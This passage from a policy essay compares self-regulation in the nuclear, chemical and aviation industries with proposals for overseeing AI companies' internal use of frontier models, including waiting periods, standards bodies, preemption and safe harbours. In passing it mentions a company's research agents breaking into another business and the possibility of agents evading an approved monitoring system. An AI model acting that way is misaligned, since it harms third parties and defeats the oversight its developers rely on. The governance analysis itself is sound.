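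The main criticism of INPO is its secrecy. INPO argues, probably correctly, that plant staff speak more freely to inspectors who will not publish what they hear. But people who live near a plant cannot find out its grade. Public Citizen, one of the groups that sued the AI companies in November 2026, tried decades earlier to obtain INPO reports that the NRC held. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release them.

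Secrecy also makes INPO's mistakes hard to study. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving less than a centimetre of lining to hold in the pressure. The damage had built up for years while INPO and the NRC were inspecting the plant. Outsiders could examine the NRC's part in this failure much more easily than INPO's.

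The two organisations also work closely together, and jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), which describes American nuclear safety to other governments. Cooperation lets the NRC use what INPO learns, but it can make the regulator complacent. POGO quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had given in to industry pressure and "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself".

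### Chemicals

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, favourable opinion of the chemical industry in the United States fell from 30% to 14%, and industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another. The main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which companies had to adopt to remain members.

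The programme's six codes contained more than 100 practices, on subjects from pollution to emergency planning. They required companies to keep reducing their waste, for example, but did not specify by how much. Each company graded its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but by 2000 it had expelled none. King and Lenox attribute this leniency partly to antitrust law, which restricts the penalties that competitors can impose on one another. AI companies would face the same difficulty if they tried to punish one another for breaking a joint waiting period.

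*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes three ways a self-regulation programme can fail. Poor performers may join to improve their image, members may stop making an effort once they have joined, and other companies may benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it.

To find out whether this had happened, King and Lenox used a federal register in which American factories must report their toxic emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with the amount they would expect from a plant of its size making similar products.

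Companies with worse emissions than expected were more likely to be members. Relative to those expectations, members' emissions also improved more slowly than non-members'. The gap was small, about a ninth of the usual variation in a company's yearly improvement. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, but few companies joined or left during the period, so this comparison could not detect much. Their safest conclusion is that membership did not speed up improvement.

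The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about two. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention to the companies outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier, compared with non-members, than they really were.

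The evidence on accidents is better for the industry. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. Companies that choose to join may differ from those that don't, so the study used the pollution regulation each company faced to predict whether it would join, assuming that this regulation affected accidents only through membership. If that assumption holds, membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction.

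That figure is probably too high. A company under heavy pressure over pollution may run its plants more carefully whether or not it joins a programme. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead compared members with similar non-members, membership prevented only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the earlier figure. This smaller effect still avoided an estimated $180 million in losses a year.

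The same two economists reached the opposite result for pollution. They studied 3,278 plants over the same years, again correcting for companies' choice to join, and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equaled nearly four years of that decline.

A company has more reason to prevent an explosion than to reduce a steady leak, because an explosion kills its own workers, destroys its equipment and makes the news. If this explains the two results, AI companies may be better at policing some dangers of internal deployment than others. They have strong reasons to prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face, but much less reason to slow research that is going well, even if its pace worries everyone else.

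### Outside certification of chemical companies

The trade association added a voluntary peer review in 1996. After Lenox presented follow-up research in 2002, a spokesman told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the old codes had been replaced by a modern management system and a mandatory security programme that outsiders would verify. From 2005, members had to hire independent auditors to certify their management systems, with the first audits to be completed by the end of 2007.

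This was close to the reform that critics had wanted, but two studies found no measurable benefit. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

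Certification may have had little to add because government rules covered about 75% of the activities in the original programme by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. The audits were also narrow. They certified that a company had a system for setting goals and tracking progress, so a company with high emissions could pass if its system was in order. Auditors under the White House Accord will likewise check an AI company's controls rather than its use of models.

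Certification has also not reduced every kind of pollution. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports that nearly 1,200 plants have outside audits and that sulphur oxide emissions have fallen 45% since 2017, but that hazardous air pollutants have risen 2%. More plants were reporting hazardous pollutants by the end of that period, so the rise alone doesn't show that the typical plant emitted more.

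### Aviation

Under American law, an aircraft manufacturer such as Boeing may not fly even its own prototype without an experimental certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Stix and colleagues reviewed the rules for experimental aircraft, reactor research and new chemicals, among others. They found recurring requirements to assess risks, share safety-critical information with selected outsiders and limit access inside the organisation. No American AI law in force requires a company to get similar permission before using its own model.

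The FAA also has to approve each new design before airlines can use it. It has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. In 2019 its acting head told Congress that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. Governments that want to examine frontier models face a similar shortage of staff, since most people who understand the models work for the companies that build them.

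Until the 2000s, the FAA usually appointed and supervised these engineers individually. In 2005 it adopted a system in which it authorises the company, which selects and manages the engineers. At the time of the 737 MAX approvals, about 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff.

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and could push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor each time it activated. During development, Boeing let the software move the tail about four times as far as in the original design, and important FAA officials did not learn of the change. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated to Boeing 79 of the 91 plans for certifying the aircraft.

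Faulty sensor readings activated the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

Investigators disagreed about how much delegation was to blame. A committee of the House of Representatives found that the FAA had delegated too much and that Boeing's engineers faced a conflict of interest. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure. But a panel appointed by the Secretary of Transportation concluded that the FAA had followed its procedures and that the delegation system was sound.

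Other failures had little to do with delegation. In a settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA staff who decided what training the MAX required. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on one. FAA engineers might therefore have missed the danger even if they had done all the checking. Delegation made them more likely to miss it, because it left the government with few people who understood the software well enough to question it.

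Congress tightened the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the employees Boeing selects, and managers who unduly pressure them can face fines. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and the FAA must review new safety-critical features itself before delegating them. The law also protects manufacturers' employees who report violations.

These reforms did not fix Boeing's factories. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not replaced the bolts that held it. The next month an expert committee required by Congress reported that Boeing employees still doubted they could raise safety concerns without retaliation. The FAA limited production to 38 MAX jets a month.

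The FAA has since given Boeing back some of its powers. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that in July 2026 Boeing regained the right to certify every finished MAX and 787. The FAA had taken over this work for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA did the final checks in alternate weeks, and the FAA returned the work after their findings were similar.

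Alternating is a sensible way to test a delegated checker, and a regulator could do something similar for AI by repeating a random sample of an assessor's tests. The test is less demanding if the company knows which weeks count, as Boeing did. These checks would also not have caught the fault in MCAS, because they establish that a finished aircraft is safe to fly under its approved design, and the MAX's design was itself dangerous.

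Design approval has become much slower. The first version of the MAX won approval in March 2017, about 13 months after its first flight. The largest, the MAX 10, first flew in June 2021 but won approval only in October 2026. OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) describes extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights before that approval. Engineering problems caused part of the delay. Still, a regulator that has failed once may demand far more evidence the next time. AI companies might consider this when they argue for light supervision.

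### Which conditions hold for AI companies

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King attributes successful self-regulation to pressure from outside the industry, impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules. The nuclear case suggests another condition, that every company loses something when one of them has an accident. The table compares the three industries on the conditions that seem to have mattered most.

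| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies before 2005 | Boeing before the crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared stake in one company's accident | Strong, because all owners help to pay | Moderate, through a shared reputation | Weak, because a rival could gain orders |
| A regulator behind the checks | The NRC can close a plant | Agencies enforced the law but not the codes | The FAA relied heavily on Boeing's work |
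| Power to punish | Higher premiums, or loss of insurance | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | The FAA could withdraw Boeing's powers, but did so only later |
| Visible results | To other operators and the NRC | Public emissions data, but self-graded compliance | Important FAA officials did not know about a major change |

Much of nuclear operators' shared stake in safety comes from federal law, which gives each company a direct financial reason to care how carefully the others run their plants. If an accident costs more than a plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all American reactors must pay what the NRC calls retrospective premiums, which can reach about $158 million per reactor, or roughly $15 billion in total.

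The main thing AI companies share is a reputation. OpenAI's failure did some harm to its rivals, because the attack on Hugging Face led to a bill that would bind all of them. Chemical companies also shared a reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one company's accident harmed the others more after a major industry crisis, and that this harm shrank after the industry set up its own programme. The programme apparently did not reduce pollution, so it may have protected companies' reputations more than the environment. The White House Accord could likewise protect the reputations of AI companies that change very little.

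Congress could give AI companies a stronger shared stake in preventing accidents by copying the nuclear premiums. If each of the five frontier developers that signed the accord owed up to $10 billion for an accident at any of them, Google would have good reason to ask whether OpenAI was monitoring its research agents. This would work best for accidents like July's, with an identifiable victim and measurable costs. It would do less about recursive self-improvement, because a company that expected to win the race might consider $10 billion a reasonable price.

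American AI companies largely lack a regulator that can intervene, and the FRONTIER Act would provide one only for imminent catastrophes. Even the NRC's support for INPO depends on politics. In a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September, the signatories questioned a revision of 47 NRC regulations and changes to how the agency oversees reactors. If the NRC became much weaker, INPO's warnings would probably carry less weight.

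The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, cannot fine members or cut off anything they need. INPO has more power over nuclear plants because a plant that lost its membership would also lose its insurance. A private AI body could acquire similar power if a licence, a government contract or access to computing depended on membership. Federal law gives the securities industry's self-regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, power to fine and expel brokers. An AI body would probably need similar legal backing to punish competitors without breaking antitrust law.

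Visibility may be the hardest condition to meet. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law made every large chemical plant publish its emissions, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. No public record shows how much of an AI company's research its models do, or what those models are allowed to change, so researchers couldn't compare companies that keep a waiting period with those that don't.

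INPO's record suggests that results may not have to be public if a regulator and other companies in the industry can see them. But most utilities in INPO's early years did not compete for customers, so letting in an engineer from another plant posed little commercial risk. Anthropic could not realistically let OpenAI's researchers spend two weeks watching how it trains its models, so independent evaluators such as METR would have to do the inspections instead. They would also have to visit more often than INPO does, because a company that finishes a frontier model every 120 days would finish six between one INPO-style inspection and the next.

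## The dispute over the two routes and proposals to combine them

Most people in the dispute over AI accept that companies must do some of the checking themselves. They disagree about whether a government should be able to compel them, how soon, and what the companies should get in return. The American nuclear industry combines industry checks with government enforcement, in that operators inspect one another and a federal regulator can close a plant.

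### The main positions

President Trump wants AI companies to police themselves. Basu reports that he praised their "tremendous self-policing" when they signed the White House Accord, and the same day he vowed not to "stifle" AI. The best argument for his view is that companies understand their models better than officials do, and that a bad rule could cause the United States to lose its lead over China. Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid disasters, though these are weakest for internal deployment.

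In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that technology develops in whatever direction makes money. He thinks a few unrestrained companies racing for customers and investors will produce terrible outcomes unless regulation changes what is profitable. He agrees with Amodei about the danger of a race, but doesn't want Amodei to set the pace, since Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. David Sacks also distrusts Anthropic's motives and suspects regulatory capture, but he draws the opposite conclusion, that companies that want to slow down should just do so.

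Sam Altman is closer to Sacks on this point than their quarrel suggests, because he thinks OpenAI can act before legislators do. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI would slow down, and that he also called for national and international standards. OpenAI named its embedded assessors two months after he promised them, and Congress could hardly have acted that fast. But OpenAI also wrote the assessors' terms, and its promise to slow down means little unless it specifies a rate that someone can check.

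Bores and colleagues, the sponsors of the state AI laws, called joint pacing "likely the only" kind of mechanism that could prevent a catastrophe. They want the companies to cooperate until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the race for more capable systems. This is a surprising concession from legislators, but probably a realistic one. The proposal's weak point is its end condition, because nobody has an agreed way to compare progress on safety with progress on capabilities, and a company could declare the condition met whenever it suited.

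Amodei wants both laws and voluntary commitments. He describes the voluntary route as a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a good practice and its rivals copy it to avoid losing staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those employers nearly always become more interested in that practice. This pressure could work well for embedded evaluators, because recruits will meet them at the office. It would do less for a waiting period, because a rival could announce one, attract recruits and then quietly ignore it.

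Amodei relies partly on imitation, but in June he also proposed mandatory tests for four risks, including automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). These tests would cover the main danger of internal deployment if they were required before internal use and not just before release.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the standards at the top of this race are "woefully inadequate". To lead the race, Anthropic also has to build ever more capable models, which pushes its rivals to hurry. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company in second place can still set an example, though a weaker one. The latter admission undercuts one of his reasons for staying in front.

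The main disagreement is over whether careful work by developers can make very capable AI safe. Amodei thinks it can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but complains that Amodei mostly asserts the rest of his claim without arguing for it. If Mowshowitz is right, a law that copied Anthropic's current practices would hold everyone to too low a standard. For example, Gould and Bostock's model suggests that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by only 37 days.

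### Which general claims hold up

The claim that promises are faster than laws is largely true. Amodei promised embedded evaluators on September 12, and METR's team had started work within 33 days. The FRONTIER Act's requirement to hire outside assessors would take effect about 18 months after the bill became law. Governments can move quickly in an emergency, as they did with export controls on Anthropic's models in June, but that order was crude.

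Companies are also better informed, but this improves the rules only if they share what they know. CSIS reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements to test models from five developers before release. Officials learn something from this about the models that companies plan to sell, but they may not learn how a company uses a model for research, which they would need to understand to write a good rule on internal deployment.

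The strongest argument for legislation is that it binds unwilling companies. Wildeford gives the example of Google, which promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and formally dropped the promise in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Google may have had good reasons, but it didn't have to persuade anyone else, whereas a company can't repeal a statute by itself. It can still move research abroad, stay under a legal threshold or decide that a $1 million fine is worth paying, so a law binds unwilling companies only if it is well written and well enforced.

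Laws can also keep bad rules in place. Wildeford cites the National Environmental Policy Act, whose reviews can take more than four years and have delayed the clean energy projects that environmentalists want. A 60-day wait could become just as harmful if companies start finishing models every month. Congress could reduce this risk by letting an agency adjust the length of the wait within limits, or by making the law expire after two years unless legislators renew it.

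Waiting for experience is also risky. Wildeford points out that a 1911 dam collapse in Austin, Pennsylvania, killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. Legislators can learn from such a disaster because most people survive it. If recursive self-improvement could cause an irreversible loss of control, they may have to accept a rule they know is imperfect.

Critics are right that some rules favour large companies. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.04% of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion and 4% at one that earns $500 million. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act avoid much of this problem by reserving their heaviest duties for large companies.

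A speed limit could also protect the leading company by lengthening its lead. If each generation of models takes 120 days, a company one generation ahead has a 120-day lead. A waiting period that stretches each generation to 150 days would extend that lead to 150 days, making it harder for challengers to catch up. Anthropic might therefore gain from the rule it proposes. That is a reason to let someone else write the details, but it doesn't make the rule a bad one, since it can benefit both Anthropic and the public.

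The last dispute is over whether voluntary commitments delay legislation or prepare the way for it. Wildeford thinks they prepare the way, because early airlines' voluntary safety practices later became the basis for federal rules. AI safety frameworks have likewise gone from company policies to state laws. But the White House used the prospect of an industry agreement as a reason to wait. It told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further, according to 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information.

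The record so far suggests that voluntary commitments make it easier to pass laws that require what companies already do, but do little to help pass laws that require more. In California, SB 53 became law after the stricter SB 1047 failed. People who want a legal waiting period therefore have good reason to want several companies to try one voluntarily first, even a short one.

### Turning a promise into a duty

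The simplest way to combine the two routes is to write a voluntary commitment into law once companies have shown that it works. CSIS compared nine state bills, laws and voluntary frameworks and found the same four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. One of the nine was a proposal Anthropic published for legislators while several states were debating their bills. Companies that help write the first draft of a law bring practical knowledge, but they tend to leave out duties they would dislike.

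Turning voluntary commitments into law is also slow. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and SB 53 took effect about 27 months later, in January 2026. The 14-day wait was adopted on November 30, 2026. If codifying it took as long, the law would take effect around the beginning of March 2029, a year after OpenAI's target date for a fully automated AI researcher.

SB 53 takes a faster approach by making a company's own framework enforceable. Legislators don't have to agree on the right threshold or waiting period, because each company picks its own. But a company can promise less, or amend its framework before doing something the framework prohibits.

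The law could set minimum contents for frameworks, such as a waiting period of at least 14 days, and delay any amendment that weakens a framework, say for 60 days after the company publishes it. A company that had just finished a model could not then cancel the 14-day wait for it. It would have to announce the change well in advance, giving employees and outsiders time to object.

The EU uses a third method, in which companies that sign its Code of Practice can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Experts can revise a code more easily than legislators can revise a statute, and signing reduces companies' legal uncertainty. But following the code is only evidence that a company is meeting a legal duty. Where the act doesn't apply to internal research, a signatory that breaks the code's commitments on such research may not have broken any law.

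### Hassabis's proposal and its model

A supervised self-regulatory organisation would combine industry rules with government power. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed one for frontier AI on July 14, 2026. Developers would share new models with the organisation 30 days before launch, and it could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). It would also create benchmarks for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026).

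Altman and Elon Musk praised Hassabis's plan, though the leading companies still disagree about who should make the final decision. Axios compares the plan with two other proposals. Amodei wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block releases from the day the agency opens. Altman prefers a US-led international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would certify countries and companies and deny those that did not comply access to models and markets.

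Hassabis modeled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American brokers, licenses securities professionals and watches the markets for manipulation. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) notes that FINRA works under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. The table compares FINRA with Hassabis's proposal and with the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning by September.

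| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The companies' planned body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal securities law | Voluntary reviews at first, perhaps binding rules later | The companies' own agreement |
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers who deal with the public | Perhaps a condition of selling models, in time | Undecided |
| Funding | Mainly member fees | The AI industry | Not announced |
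| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and bars | Possible loss of access to the market | Not announced |
| Government oversight | The SEC approves rules and reviews penalties | Federal | None |

FINRA's history gives some support to starting with voluntary membership. Congress first allowed brokers to form self-regulating associations in 1938, and joining FINRA's predecessor was voluntary. But members could deny outsiders the discounts they gave one another, so staying out was expensive. Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all brokers 45 years later, in 1983, and the association operated under a statute and a federal supervisor throughout. The move to compulsory membership might come sooner for an AI body if government buyers or data centre owners gave its members better terms.

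Funding would be harder for an AI body than for FINRA, which has more than 3,000 member firms and can risk angering any one of them. If five AI companies paid equal shares, the budget would fall by a fifth if one left in protest. Compulsory fees would solve this, but they would require a law.

FINRA's powers to investigate and punish are the most useful part of its approach for restricting internal deployment. FINRA can demand records and testimony from its members and bar anyone who refuses to cooperate. In 2021 it ordered the online broker Robinhood to pay about $70 million, including compensation to customers. An AI body with similar powers could demand a company's computing logs and check whether staff had used a new model during a waiting period.

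However, a bar hurts a broker because they have to deal with customers to earn anything. An AI company that lost the right to sell a new model could still use it for research, and might accept the lost sales if it expected the next model to be worth far more. To restrict internal deployment, the body would need the power to stop the company from using the model.

The SEC's supervision makes such strong powers easier to defend. The agency must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, and brokers can appeal penalties to it. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine Securities until the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body may not exercise that much government power unchecked. An AI body's order that a company stop using a model might likewise have to wait for an agency's review, which could take longer than a 14-day waiting period.

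FINRA's failure to catch Bernard Madoff also shows the danger of giving an oversight body narrow authority. FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Madoff's brokerage but missed the largest known Ponzi scheme, which he ran through an investment advisory business outside FINRA's authority. A review that FINRA commissioned found that its examiners had still come across facts they should have pursued. An AI body that examined only models meant for sale could similarly miss dangerous research at the same company.

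Hassabis's 30-day review before launch could miss months of internal use. Suppose a company finishes a model on March 1, starts using it for research that day and launches it on July 1. The standards body would receive the model around June 1, after the company had used it for three months to help build its successor. The power to coordinate a slowdown could restrict internal work, but the body would learn of the danger late. If the company never launched the model, the review would not happen.

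### The companies' plan for a standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a standards body before Amodei called for coordination in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI publicly confirmed the work on September 15, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had not announced a launch by early December.

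The companies had originally wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order for a joint public-private body, but the order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed the idea, 李 reports. Zuckerberg also reportedly advised Trump against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). SAFA would therefore call itself a self-regulator, as FINRA does, but without the SEC's backing.

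SAFA would support outside testing of models before deployment, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, certify auditors, and specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. Its planners had not decided whether it would test models itself or leave that to CAISI, which some of them thought had too few resources.

The reported plan doesn't mention internal use, and its testing seems to concern release, although "deployment" could be read more widely. Incident reports could cover internal agents, as the Hugging Face attack shows they should. The work on existing commitments is more promising because Anthropic's 14-day wait is now one of them. SAFA could define when training ends, what counts as capability research and which records a company must keep, but only for companies that had promised such a wait. No other frontier developer is known to have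 done so.

SAFA's membership may limit it further. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, but could be added later if their models became capable enough. Leaving them out at first would spare smaller developers some costs, and it weakens the charge that the leading developers want to burden their competitors. But it would also let a company that opposed SAFA stay outside it while catching up.

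The advisers' independence is another difficulty. The list of possible scientific advisers, not all of whom the planners had approached yet, included Beth Barnes, who leads METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. Both know the subject well. But METR would be an obvious candidate for certification as an auditor, and Barnes could not credibly help to judge her own organisation.

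Rubio-Licht reports that Musk has suggested a different check, in which the leading American companies and three or four Chinese ones would test each other's models before release. Rivals have the skill to find faults and a strong motive to look for them, but they also have a motive to exaggerate what they find. And no company would willingly show a rival an unreleased model that was improving its research.

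Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) proposes a better compromise in response to an offer AI executives made to G7 leaders. Governments would accept the companies' help with standards, but would also involve officials and civil society and make the results enforceable. For SAFA, that would mean using the companies' technical work while a public agency decided which standards became binding. The agency could also add rules on internal use that the companies had left out.

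### Preemption as the price of federal rules

Companies and some legislators want concessions in exchange for stronger federal rules, including preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. In 2025, Congress considered and then dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that included no federal rules to replace them. That December, Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

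Later proposals offered more in return. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who later sponsored the FRONTIER Act, released a 269-page draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, four leading developers would have faced audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions and consumer advocates objected, and a safety group told Roll Call (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

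*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a larger trade that Senate negotiators were working on in September. The draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws. The blocking power could be far more useful than those state laws, none of which lets an official stop internal use. Whether it would help restrict internal deployment depends on whether "block" means stopping a model's release or stopping work on it.

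The case for preemption is that a catastrophe would not be confined to one state, and that one competent federal agency could examine models better than several small state offices. Companies would also follow a single set of definitions. However, the three state laws on frontier AI are so similar that complying with all of them is probably a modest burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

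One argument against a freeze on state rules is that it could be half over before outside assessments begin. This would happen if a three-year freeze began when a federal law passed and the assessments began 18 months later, as they might under the FRONTIER Act. States would also lose the chance to try stricter rules, such as the outside evaluations that Illinois already requires, and Congress would have fewer examples to learn from.

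Amodei opposes broad preemption and wants federal law to be mainly a floor, so that states can go further in most areas. Mowshowitz would limit preemption for frontier AI to the specific matters that the federal law covers, but he is more willing to accept it for questions such as deepfakes and content labels. Congress could also make preemption conditional, so that state duties would lapse only when the matching federal duty took effect and would apply again if the federal agency stopped enforcing it. That would give companies a single set of rules without leaving a period in which no rules were enforced.

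### Safe harbours

The other incentive is a legal safe harbour, which would protect a company from some lawsuits if it followed approved standards. Since 2018, Ohio has let companies that follow a recognised security framework use this as a defence if customers sue over a data breach. In 2025 a California bill, SB 813, originally offered AI developers a comparable defence against some injury claims if a private body had certified their models.

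A safe harbour gives companies a reason to join a standards body before membership is compulsory, and makes the cost of an accident more predictable. Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed, Part II* supports limited liability by arguing that the United States set federal standards for several earlier technologies that modern life depends on, and protected the providers from most lawsuits over their customers' misuse. It would be odd to hold an electricity company responsible for everything people do with electricity.

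This argument fits released models much better than internal ones, because when a company's own agents break into another business, no customer has misused anything. Hyperdimensional accepts that many providers of the earlier technologies remain liable for their own misconduct. A safe harbour based on that history should therefore exclude harm from internal deployment, or at least harm caused by the company's own carelessness in supervising it.

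Amodei opposes a safe harbour for companies that comply with AI legislation. He thinks they should still pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. This seems right, because standards in this field may be out of date within months. Under a safe harbour, a company that knew its research agents could evade an approved monitoring system would have little legal reason to replace it.

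Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but thinks it is not enough on its own, because a company can cause more damage than it can pay for. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $5 trillion in damage could pay for at most a fifth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would make it care about only part of the risk. This supports adding rules that apply before anyone gets hurt, but it does little to justify giving up lawsuits in exchange for them.
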